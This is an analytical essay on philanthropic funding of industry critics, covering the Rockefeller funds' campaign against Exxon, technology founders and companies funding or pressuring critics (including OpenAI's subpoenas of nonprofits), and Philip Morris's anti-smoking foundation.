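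The Rockefeller Brothers Fund announced in September 2014 that it would sell its fossil fuel investments. By 2010 it was spending its whole sustainable development budget on climate change while still investing in fossil fuels, and Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Fossil Fuel Divestment* attributes the decision to the "moral tension" between the two. The fund's president, Stephen Heintz, told CNNMoney (2015) that the decision was mainly moral but that the board also saw economic reasons to leave. The fund promised to cut coal and tar sands, two of the most polluting fuels, to less than 1% of its portfolio by the end of 2014, and then to work out how to sell the rest. It expected to need three years, partly because outside managers ran some of the money. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund (2025) says it has since used side agreements to commit some managers to avoiding fossil fuels.

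The Family Fund followed in March 2016. According to Sustainable Brands' *Rockefeller Family, Who Built Fortune on Fossil Fuels, Dumping Oil Stocks*, Wasserman said fossil fuels were about 6% of the fund's holdings, which would be roughly $8 million. The fund sold its Exxon shares at once, aimed to keep coal and oil sands below 1% of the portfolio, and promised to sell its other fossil fuel holdings "as quickly as possible". It said there was "no sane rationale" for companies to keep exploring for new oil and gas (Fortune, 2016), and it singled out Exxon's conduct as "morally reprehensible".

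These two decisions fit the definition of divestment much better than the Gates trust's unexplained sale of Exxon shares in 2014, because both funds gave their reasons and promised not to reinvest.

The Rockefeller Foundation decided to divest in 2020. Its investment statement the following April still gave the endowment's main purpose as maximising returns for the risk taken (Rockefeller Foundation, 2021). A board with that purpose can comfortably sell oil shares only if it doesn't expect to lose money by doing so. An article on the decision, *How the Rockefeller Foundation, Founded with Oil Riches, Chose to Divest*, called fossil fuels a perilous investment even apart from morality.

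### The journalism and what it found

In 2015 the Family Fund gave $200,000 to a reporting project at Columbia University's journalism school, and the Brothers Fund gave the same amount to the news site InsideClimate News, according to E&E News' *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family*. The Family Fund was the Columbia project's leading funder, and the Brothers Fund also contributed to it.

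Kaiser and Wasserman openly say they thought a company as sophisticated as Exxon must have understood climate science for business reasons, even while it paid groups that denied it. They hoped that if reporters could prove this, the public would see the debate over climate change as manufactured and support stronger policies.

The reporters found a great deal of evidence in Exxon's own records. In 1977 a company scientist, James Black, told Exxon's management committee that scientists overwhelmingly blamed fossil fuels for rising carbon dioxide. In 1982 Roger Cohen, the director of an Exxon laboratory, wrote that a "clear scientific consensus" had emerged that carbon dioxide would double in the second half of the 21st century and warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1988, after a severe drought and heatwave had made global warming front-page news, a public affairs manager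 drafted a memo setting out a new company position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

Exxon's business decisions are harder to dismiss than its memos as evidence that it took climate science seriously. In 1980 it paid $400 million for rights to a gas field in the South China Sea, but it left the field undeveloped. Its scientists had found that the gas contained so much carbon dioxide that extracting it would create the world's largest single source of carbon dioxide emissions. Exxon also strengthened its Arctic installations against rising seas and thawing ground, according to the second part of the essay in The New York Review of Books. Yet in 1997 its chief executive told an oil conference that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

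InsideClimate News published its first articles in September 2015, about three weeks before the Columbia team's work appeared in the Los Angeles Times. Much of the story would therefore have come out without the Columbia project, and the Family Fund's grant mostly paid for confirmation and further detail. The Family Fund had also funded InsideClimate News, but Kaiser and Wasserman wrote that they did not know the site was working on the same subject.

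### Prosecutors, subpoenas and a stolen email

Besides supporting journalism, the Family Fund told state attorneys general that Exxon seemed to have hidden the business risks of climate change from its investors. After the articles appeared, New York began investigating whether Exxon had committed fraud. Massachusetts, California and the Virgin Islands opened their own inquiries, and thirteen more attorneys general said they were considering doing the same.

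Exxon sued to stop several of the investigations, and the Virgin Islands agreed in June 2016 to drop its subpoena, according to the American Institute of Physics. When the Family Fund announced its divestment, an Exxon spokesman said he was not surprised, because "they're already funding a conspiracy against us". Exxon also subpoenaed its critics, and by December 2016 both Rockefeller funds had asked a federal court to cancel the subpoenas, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Advocates Fight Back Against Exxon's Subpoenas* (2016).

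A second set of demands came from Congress in May 2016, when Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, wrote to the seventeen attorneys general and eight nonprofits, including both funds. He accused them of a coordinated effort to deprive companies and scientists of their right to free speech, and demanded their correspondence with each other about investigating the company. After they refused twice, he subpoenaed the nonprofits and two of the attorneys general. Kaiser and Wasserman pointed out that oil and gas companies had given Smith more campaign money than any other industry. They said the Family Fund could afford its legal fees but that the same demands would cripple many smaller groups. Nonprofits critical of AI companies have since faced the same problem.

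Exxon's best evidence of a conspiracy was an email about a meeting of campaigners and lawyers at the Family Fund's office in January 2016. The email listed possible goals, including persuading the public that Exxon was "a corrupt institution" and delegitimizing the company "as a political actor". The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Free Beacon reported on the email that April, and Exxon quoted the agenda in court.

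Hackers had stolen the email, according to Grist's *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*. US prosecutors later charged Amit Forlit, an Israeli private investigator, and allege that a public affairs firm hired him on behalf of an oil company matching Exxon's description. In court documents, Forlit named the firm as DCI Group, which had long worked for Exxon. Both companies deny involvement. According to Michigan Public (2025), prosecutors in an earlier case against Forlit's associate Aviram Azari wrote that Exxon had defended itself using news stories based on stolen material, but they did not accuse Exxon or DCI of wrongdoing.

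Britain extradited Forlit to the US in April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). In October he was still awaiting trial, with a hearing expected on December 10, and his lawyer had about four million pages of evidence to read (Tin Tức, *Thám tử người Israel đối mặt với án phạt tù*).

### Whether the money discredits the findings

Exxon and its critics agree on most of the facts about the campaign. According to WNYC's *The Family that Made Exxon Is Now a Thorn in Its Side*, Reeves Wiedeman, who wrote about the family for New York magazine, found that the descendants did not deny coordinating their efforts and saw nothing wrong with it. *The threat lingers*, an editorial in the trade journal Oil & Gas Journal, described meetings at the Family Fund in 2012 and 2016, the grant to Columbia and the approach to attorneys general as parts of one crusade.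 The editorial's account of the sequence is fair, but it leaves open whether Exxon did what the reporters said it did.

A funder's motives matter most when readers have to trust the investigator. The Columbia team's most important evidence is memos that Exxon's own staff wrote decades before the grant, including Cohen's from 1982, and anyone can read them. The Family Fund's hopes for the project would have been a serious reason for doubt if the team had relied instead on anonymous sources or on a statistical model with many adjustable assumptions.

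The Family Fund still owned Exxon shares in 2015, so it was paying for research that could lower the value of its own portfolio, though the holding was too small to matter much. The fund's political interest was the real concern, because it wanted evidence that would help it win an argument over policy.

That interest could have influenced which company the reporters chose and which documents they emphasised. Exxon says its critics "cherry-picked" its records, and notes that it published climate research for decades, including nearly fifty peer-reviewed papers by one of its scientists. Kaiser and Wasserman reply that hardly anyone outside the field read those papers, while Exxon's newspaper advertisements reached a huge audience. This is a good answer to the claim that publishing research disproves deception, but it doesn't show that the quoted memos are typical of the company's files.

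The second team's work is also a less independent check than it first appears. The Brothers Fund was one of InsideClimate News's largest funders, and the fund's sustainable development director, Michael Northrop, sat on the site's board. The site disclosed both facts when it reported on the subpoenas. Two teams of reporters with the same funder can still check each other's facts, but they are less likely to correct a shared choice of subject.

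Lawsuits can provide a much better test of cherry-picking, which is access to the rest of the files. Massachusetts has sued Exxon, and in October 2026 its attorney general filed documents that nobody outside the case had seen, with new details of the company's internal deliberations. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, thinks they strengthen the state's case. His outlet is InsideClimate News under a slightly different name, so Exxon would make the same objection to him, but a court will also hear Exxon's side.

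The funding did hurt the campaign in another way. It let Exxon talk about the funding instead of the memos, and it gave people who already distrusted environmentalists a reason to ignore the memos. The Family Fund made this worse by also lobbying prosecutors about Exxon. It was entitled to lobby, but it couldn't also expect people to treat it as a neutral sponsor of research.

### The lawsuits by the end of 2026

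The early court rulings were mixed. A federal judge dismissed Exxon's suit against the New York and Massachusetts attorneys general in 2018. In 2019, a New York judge ruled for Exxon in the state's fraud case, which concerned what the company had told investors about how it accounted for future climate costs.

Most of the later suits claim instead that oil companies deceived the public and should pay part of the cost of floods, fires and heat. Nearly 40 were pending in July 2026, and at least five had reached discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents (Grist's *As Climate Lawsuits Advance, the Oil Industry Enters 'Panic Mode'*). Other courts have dismissed suits, including those by Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*.

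The outcome may depend on a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against Exxon and Suncor in 2018. Colorado's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in May 2025, reasoning that a large damages award is not the same as regulation. A federal appeals court had taken nearly the opposite view in a suit by New York City, according to Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026).

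The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal, which the Trump administration supported, on October 5, 2026. Justice Kavanaugh repeatedly said that the court's precedents make air pollution across state lines a federal matter, while Justice Kagan compared the case to the suits against tobacco and opioid companies. Justice Alito did not take part, so the court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. CBS News expects a decision by summer 2027 (*Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*).

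Some judges have not waited, and on November 2 an Oregon judge allowed Multnomah County's suit to continue against every company except Valero, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Federal Scientist Shared Draft Climate Lesson For Judges With Lawyer*. The industry has also sought protection from legislatures, and Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana have recently passed laws shielding fossil fuel companies from such suits.

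The Supreme Court is deciding whether federal law blocks the claims and whether it can hear the appeal yet. Neither question depends on what Exxon knew in 1982, so a ruling for Exxon would not mean that the journalists were wrong.

### What selling shares does to a company

When an investor sells an oil share, somebody else has to buy it. If enough investors refuse to own oil, the remaining ones must hold more of it than they would like, and they will do so only if the shares are cheap enough to promise a higher return. This raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. In principle, some drilling projects then stop being worthwhile.

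The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect is in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. It depends on how much of investors' wealth refuses to own the industry, how large the industry is, and how closely its shares move with the rest of the market. In a simple version of such a model, where oil shares are as volatile as the market as a whole, the rise in the cost of capital is approximately

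*P* × *s* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *f* / (1 − *f*)

Here *P* is the extra return that investors demand for owning shares instead of safe assets, *s* is the industry's share of the market, *ρ* is the correlation between the industry's shares and other shares, and *f* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who have divested. The correlation matters because the remaining investors can offset the risk of owning more oil shares by holding fewer of the shares that move with them.

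Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 6%, oil companies are 5% of the market, the correlation is 0.8, and investors with 10% of all wealth have sold their oil shares. The cost of capital rises by 6% × 0.05 × 0.36 × 0.11, or about 0.012 percentage points. A company that had to offer its shareholders an 8% return would now have to offer 8.012%, which would hardly ever change whether it drilled a well. If investors with half of all wealth divested, the rise would be about 0.11 points, and a rise of one point would require divestment by investors with about 90% of all wealth. If oil shares had twice the market's variance, these figures would double but still be small at realistic levels of divestment.

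Berk and van Binsbergen likewise concluded that the effect of divestment is too small to meaningfully change companies' investment decisions. They also could not detect an effect in companies whose ethical ratings had changed. They recommended that investors keep their shares and use their votes. The Family Fund's $8 million could not have made a measurable difference to Exxon, so Cheryl Scott was probably right that nobody at an oil company would notice if the Gates Foundation sold.

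*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, explains why voting shares can be much stronger than selling them. If a company spent $100 million to prevent $300 million of harm to other people, a shareholder who owns a millionth of it would lose $100, and everyone together would gain a net $200 million. Even if she cares about other people's money only a millionth as much as her own, that gain is worth $200 to her, so she votes yes. The vote passes even if most shareholders care this little about others. If she sells her shares instead, a selfish buyer can take them over and the company carries on as before.

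The result depends on most shareholders caring at least slightly about the harm. If most are entirely selfish, Broccardo and colleagues find that selling works better than voting, though neither usually achieves the best outcome. Their model also assumes that shareholders get to vote on the right question and that the company acts on the result. At Exxon, the Rockefellers tried for years and lost every vote. Other shareholders may have been indifferent to the harm, or they may have doubted that the resolutions would reduce it. Either way, by the time the funds sold, the family had good evidence that its votes were achieving little.

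Divestment can also work through stigma, by making an industry less respectable. The Brothers Fund's name made it unusually well suited to this, and Heintz told CNNMoney that many foundations and universities called him for advice on divesting. Those calls show that the fund influenced other investors, but not that it affected oil production. Exxon's angry reaction suggests that it cared about its reputation, but it was reacting to prosecutors and newspaper articles as well as to the sale. And the industry was hardly an outcast in 2026. *They're pulling out all the stops* (Sanders, 2026), an article from an outlet linked to a group that backs the lawsuits, reports that the industry had large profits and strong support from the federal government.

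### What selling did to the Brothers Fund

The Brothers Fund earned 7.76% a year in the first five years after its decision to divest, compared with 6.71% for a benchmark of 70% stocks and 30% bonds. On $860 million, that difference would amount to about $60 million over the five years, before subtracting grants.

This is good evidence that a foundation can sell its oil shares and still do well, but weak evidence that selling them raised its returns. If oil companies had made up 7% of the benchmark's shares, or about 5% of the whole benchmark, they would have had to trail everything else by about 21 percentage points a year to explain the gap. The fund's managers made many other choices in those years, some of which probably helped. Five years is also a short period in a business whose profits rise and fall with the oil price.

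The longer record also looks good, but its details are less certain. ImpactAlpha's *Without oil, Rockefeller Brothers Fund demonstrates mission-aligned outperformance* gives the same 7.76% for the decade to 2024, though the fund reports that figure for the first five years. A consultant's 2025 review, which the fund helped produce, found that the fund had beaten its main benchmark. By then, the endowment had grown to about $1.3 billion.

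The Brothers Fund gave up an entire industry for moral reasons and apparently lost nothing by it. This weakens the argument of the Gates Foundation's managers, who had defended investing in polluters as a way to pay for grants.

### Why descendants could do it

Most of this would have been difficult for a living founder, whose wealth, friendships and pride are often tied to the company. By 2015 the Rockefellers' charities had none of these problems. Nobody in the family ran Exxon, the Family Fund had only 6% of its money in fossil fuels, and the company could not take back a fortune that had left it generations earlier. Exxon could still impose legal costs on the Family Fund, but the fund could pay them with its own money.

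Wiedeman thought some descendants also wanted to make amends for the source of their money. A founder would be unlikely to share that motive, because it would mean admitting that making the fortune did harm. The family name helped as well, because journalists who might have ignored an $8 million sale by an ordinary charity reported that the Rockefellers were abandoning oil.

The Rockefeller funds were slow to act despite their independence. The first of them announced that it would divest 26 years after Exxon drafted its 1988 policy of emphasising uncertainty. Family members spent more than ten of those years in private talks with executives, as people with a long family connection to a company might be expected to do first. Kaiser and Wasserman thought the best chance to start replacing fossil fuels had come around 1980, so even a very independent funder can miss the best time to act.

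## Technology fortunes that pay for criticism of technology companies

Some technology founders have backed critics of their industry much sooner than the Rockefeller heirs, who turned against Exxon generations after John D. Rockefeller made his fortune in oil. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, has backed campaigns against monopolies, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of the online marketplace eBay, supported the former employee who leaked Facebook's internal documents. Google and Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of its parent company, funded a think tank that employed one of Google's best-known critics until it dismissed him.

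### Hughes and the Anti-Monopoly Fund

Hughes left Facebook in 2007, and in 2019 he argued in the New York Times that the government should break it up. That October he announced a $10 million Anti-Monopoly Fund at the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2016 mainly to promote a guaranteed income, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019). Hughes provided part of the money, and the Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019) describes the funders as a mix of institutions, family foundations and individual donors. The Ford, Hewlett and Knight foundations joined, as did Omidyar Network, one of Omidyar's philanthropic organisations.

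In 2020 the fund gave $1,625,000 to 14 organisations, an average of about $116,000 each, according to BloombergQuint's *Anti-Monopoly Fund Funnels $1 Million into Antitrust Efforts*. The recipients included research institutions, small business groups and public-interest campaigns. The Ford Foundation (2022) later gave the fund $975,000, then another $750,000 five months after that.

The effect of the grants is hard to judge. US regulators were already examining the largest technology companies when the fund made its 2020 grants, so those grants did not start the scrutiny. The grants may have helped small groups take part in the debate, but $116,000 pays for only one or two employees.

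### Omidyar and the Facebook whistleblower

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the company's internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and testified to a Senate committee on October 5, 2021. Dugan (2021), in *Whistleblowers run Silicon Valley now*, called her testimony revelatory even though it followed weeks of articles based on the documents.

Politico reported later that month that Omidyar was helping Haugen. According to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, he had given $150,000 in 2020 to Whistleblower Aid, the group that provided her lawyers, and his organisation Luminate ran her press and government relations in Europe. The $150,000 may have been general support for the group, since he gave it the year before Haugen went public. Luminate helped her more directly, and it promised to support "a broad public debate" about her evidence in a statement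 quoted in motoring.co.za's *Meet the tech billionaire and organisation behind Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen*.

In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Greenwald argued that the campaign aimed to end the internet's role as a place for dissent outside the control of states and oligarchs. That is an objection to the policies Haugen's supporters might want. It gives no reason to doubt the documents, which were Facebook's own records, just as the most important evidence against Exxon came from Exxon's files.

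The secrecy is a better ground for complaint. Politico was the first to report Omidyar's support, according to RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), so the public watched Haugen testify without knowing that a billionaire with strong views on technology policy was helping her. Luminate could have announced its role before the hearing without harming her case much.

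### Why Open Markets left New America

New America, a Washington think tank founded in 1999, raised money from Silicon Valley early on. By 2017 it had received about $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family foundation. Schmidt had chaired its board, and its main conference room was called the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab. The think tank also employed Barry Lynn, whose Open Markets programme studied monopolies and criticised Google.

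Lynn first clashed seriously with New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, in June 2016, when he organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak about the dangers of concentrated corporate power. Slaughter told him in an email that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and that he was "imperiling funding for others". She also wanted to know why he had not given Google more notice, according to Washingtonian (2018).

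A year later, the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets praised the fine in a 150-word statement. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his programme had to leave. She offered him two months to turn it into a separate organisation, but he took the story to the New York Times, and New America dismissed him on August 30, 2017.

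Lynn said his boss, Slaughter, had made it very clear that Google and Schmidt were unhappy. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), his colleague Sarah Miller said Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt was prepared to withdraw his funding from the whole institution unless the team left. Miller's account is weak evidence of what Schmidt said, because she was repeating what Slaughter had reportedly told Lynn about a conversation with him.

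Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false". In a statement from New America (2017), she said that Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet its standards of openness and collegiality, and that after more than ten years Google already knew his views. A Google spokesperson denied that Schmidt had threatened the funding and said the company's 2017 contribution was unchanged. New America's chair also denied any threat or interference, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*.

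The unchanged contribution proves little, because a donor who had got his way would also have kept giving. The findings of a consultant hired by the board support Slaughter better. He interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America and found that most of the employees among them were confident of its independence. They generally did not blame funders for Lynn's departure.

The emails do not show whether Schmidt demanded the dismissal. New America published Slaughter's side but left out Lynn's replies. The Intercept (2017) obtained the replies and found that Lynn had been friendly and had acknowledged Slaughter's difficult position. He also told her at the time that he thought he had to go because of Google's reaction to the statement, which she denied.

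But the emails do show that Google's money affected how Slaughter managed Lynn's work. Even by her account, his offence was failing to warn colleagues about work that could affect them, and she had told him in 2016 exactly how it could. After his dismissal, she told staff that "basic courtesy" required warning donors about something really bad. New America had no rule requiring this, and decided against adopting an official policy on it in a later internal review.

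Lynn had also discouraged Warren from giving her speech at New America's annual conference, as she originally wanted, because it might make senior people uncomfortable. He mentioned this in an email a year before his dismissal, when he had no reason to invent it. The email is a rare record of a critic changing his behaviour because of a donor's money without the donor having to ask.

A less famous episode shows more clearly how the prospect of money could affect New America's work. The head of Sakti3, a battery company, spoke to Slaughter about funding New America and complained about an investigation of the company by Steve LeVine, a New America fellow. Slaughter passed the objections to LeVine's editor. She later apologised to him for interfering.

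New America could not easily afford to lose a large donor. It had no endowment, and going into 2017 it privately forecast an $11 million fall in its net assets. Corporations provided 12% of its revenue in 2016, up from 5% two years earlier. It now publishes how much each donor gives and for what purpose. This lets outsiders see how much it depends on a company but does not reduce that dependence. Lynn's team continued its work as the independent Open Markets Institute.

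### How many academics have taken technology money

Universities also depend on technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

The two brothers listed 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched each person's website and CV for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could not find enough information to tell whether 118 of the researchers had received any. The headline percentages leave these people out, but a reader can calculate how much including them could change the result.

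| Researchers | Number | Funded, among those with known funding | Funded, if none of the unknowns were | Funded, if all of the unknowns were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 58% | 39% | 71% |

Under a broader definition that also counts graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 AI ethics researchers with known histories had a tie to one of the companies.

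Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". That figure counts everyone who had received such money at any point in their career, which was 19 of 33 people. Researchers with an ethics paper were no more likely to have received it than AI researchers in general. This suggests the companies were funding AI research of all kinds rather than singling out ethicists to win over. An ethicist with a grant for other work may still hesitate to criticise the company that paid for it.

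The study measured the size of a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, but did not test whether funded researchers reached friendlier conclusions. The tobacco comparison is meant to supply the missing evidence of influence. The tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who often controlled its grants rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Researchers know this because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their files. No such files exist for technology companies' grants, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics.

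They accept other limits too. People generally think technology has done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. It is also much easier to link a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. Academics often need a company's permission to study its systems, so refusing all contact could prevent critical research as well as friendly research. The four universities are also elite and may attract unusual amounts of company money.

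The paper divided its readers. Academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial", according to *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021). Mohamed Abdalla admitted in the paper that he used the comparison with tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might affect research. This was risky, since disgust may make readers notice a conflict of interest but can also make them assume the worst about it. He disclosed that he had interned at Google and that some of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

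Abdalla proposed a central body to manage companies' grants to elite universities, so that no researcher would depend directly on one company. He doubted it would happen and warned that the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry would resist it. Foundations can offer a smaller alternative by funding critics directly. Timnit Gebru said Google fired her after she resisted efforts to suppress her research on AI language systems. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Its backers included the MacArthur and Ford foundations, according to Biometric Update.

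### Whether donors spare their own companies

A donor who made money in technology could use philanthropy to attack competitors. The clearest example is a corporate donor, Oracle. The software firm, which was in a long dispute with Google, funded the Campaign for Accountability, which published a report criticizing Google's payments to academics. Google questioned the report because of Oracle's money. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google was thereby accepting that a company's funding can distort research, which was the charge against its own grants.

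Hughes is a good counterexample because he called for the breakup of the company that made him rich. Omidyar is harder to judge because eBay competes with Amazon for online shoppers and could benefit from tougher antitrust enforcement. If he still owns eBay shares, some of his grants could raise their value, though he might support the same groups without owning any.

The grant records do not show donors steering money towards criticism of their rivals. The Anti-Monopoly Fund's 2020 recipients studied several industries, and one of Ford's grants was explicitly for a "multi-sector" movement. With so many foundations contributing, no single founder could easily stop the fund from supporting criticism of a particular company. A stronger test would compare the companies each grantee criticised with the shares each donor held at the time, but grant records list neither.

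Bias could also enter earlier, because some founders may be more likely than others to become critics. Hughes called for Facebook's breakup 12 years after leaving the company, and the public may hear mostly from founders who have also left.

### OpenAI's demands for its critics' records

Companies can also make their critics' funding the main issue in a dispute, as Exxon did with the Rockefellers. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in April 2026, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

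One of the seven was Encode, a group with three staff that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. A sheriff's deputy also delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, who works there, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, Kwon told critics that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, that subpoenas were routine and that delivery by a sheriff was standard. Another Decoder article reported that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, accused the groups of dodging questions about who was funding them.

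Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he conceded that a request to Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith. But OpenAI had also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). Kwon had suggested that the group appeared suddenly around the time of Musk's lawsuit. Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk and would gladly have told OpenAI so if asked.

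OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics. If Musk had secretly funded them, judges and legislators would have wanted to know, just as readers of the Campaign for Accountability's report needed to know about Oracle. That reason does not justify asking about a nonprofit's conversations with legislators about a bill, or for the names of former employees who had spoken to it in confidence. Even if the nonprofit never handed over those names, the demand could discourage other employees from coming forward.

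Arguments about who pays for criticism of AI have since extended to journalism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* examined the Tarbell Center, which supports early-career technology reporters. The center's backers include Coefficient Giving, which manages the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife.

Such a dispute can be expensive for a small group even if the accusation is false. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news of the subpoena. A group with a handful of staff may also need a donor to pay for its defence, and the company can then ask who that donor is.

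## A tobacco company as sole funder of an anti-smoking foundation

Unlike New America, which had other donors when its relationship with Google became awkward, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had only Philip Morris International, which pledged $960 million over 12 years. The company could easily afford the $80 million a year. Tobacco Tactics cites an estimate that it was spending about twice as much each year to sponsor Ferrari's Formula One team.

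### How the foundation began

Derek Yach, the founder and first president, was a former senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO). He had helped develop the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the international treaty on reducing smoking. He launched the foundation in September 2017 at a conference that the tobacco industry helped pay for.

Yach had already settled much of the plan with the company. His memoirs, quoted on the website of SEATCA, a Southeast Asian tobacco-control alliance, describe a visit to Lausanne that summer when he and people from Philip Morris were "putting the finishing touches on who was going to be on the board" and on the foundation's priorities. The foundation's website later said that Yach had picked the first board "in an independent manner", which is hard to reconcile with the memoirs. In *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a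 Smoke-Free World’*, van der Eijk, Bero and Malone found the meaning of that phrase unclear.

The foundation's charter committed it to "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less dangerous sources of nicotine, such as e-cigarettes or devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris International already sold one of these devices, IQOS, in 38 countries. The company wanted to convert smokers to such products, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in KFF's *Philip Morris International Launches $1B Foundation To Reduce Global Tobacco Smoking*. If the foundation persuaded smokers and regulators that switching was a good idea, its only donor stood to gain customers.

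### The case for taking the money

Yach argued mainly that existing policies were too slow. More than a billion people smoked, and smoking killed one person every six seconds, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017). If smokers who couldn't quit switched to something much safer, many would live longer, even if a tobacco company made money from it.

This is a serious argument, and the foundation's academic critics accepted part of it. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, agreed that some of the new products may help to reduce smoking deaths, but objected to letting the manufacturers take part in the science and the policy. For example, the claim that IQOS emits 90% to 95% less of the harmful substances in cigarette smoke came from Philip Morris International's own studies, and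 lower emissions do not show how much less disease the device causes.

Critics also doubted that the company wanted people to stop smoking. Myers (2017) said in *If Philip Morris Is Serious About a “Smoke-Free World”* that the company should stop marketing cigarettes and fighting efforts to reduce smoking. The company answered a similar letter from 123 health groups by saying that its customers would buy other brands if it stopped selling cigarettes. That is probably true, but it does not explain why the company had spent about $24 million opposing large health warnings in Uruguay that would have applied to its competitors too.

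The founders' second argument was that important research had no funder. Ehsan Latif, one of the foundation's leaders, said it would pay for neglected parts of the tobacco treaty, including help for people trying to quit and for tobacco farmers. The WHO agreed that many questions about harm reduction were unanswered, but said tobacco companies should not fund the research to answer them. Yach had also claimed that most development agencies and research bodies were retreating from their commitments. The cited paper's author disputed this, and a correction removed the claim.

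The research seems needed, but that is a better reason for somebody to fund it than for Philip Morris International to help choose the questions. The McCabe Centre, a legal research group, pointed out that the charter left no room for work on stopping people from taking up tobacco or on helping smokers quit without a substitute.

Yach also denied that the company's money created a conflict of interest, telling a South African broadcaster in January 2018 that he saw "a confluence of interest". He was partly right, because the company and public health could both gain when a smoker switched to IQOS. But the company loses a customer when a smoker gives up nicotine, and gains one when a teenager who has never smoked starts using its products. By Thompson's definition, the foundation had a conflict even if its interests and the company's often coincided.

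### The published safeguards

The foundation's third defence was its rules. It published its charter, bylaws and agreement with Philip Morris International, and said these documents kept the company out of its governance and funding decisions. Tobacco Asia reported that the foundation would also choose its research, own its data and be free to publish. Yach said the arrangement met criteria for accepting tobacco money that the public health researcher Joanna Cohen and her colleagues had proposed in 2009, but Cohen said it did not.

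Van der Eijk and colleagues checked the documents in 2018 and found several loopholes. Yach had said that no board member could have ties to a tobacco company, but they found no such rule. A director with a financial interest in a tobacco company had to tell the board, and the other directors could then waive the conflict. A director would also chair the committee overseeing the science. The board could dismiss that committee's members without giving a reason, and no outsider had to review any of this.

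These were weaknesses in the rules, not proof that anyone had broken them. The three researchers could not tell whether any director had a conflict of interest, because the foundation had not posted the disclosure statements its bylaws required. One of the researchers had already criticised the foundation publicly, but their joint analysis was peer-reviewed and relied on documents anyone could read.

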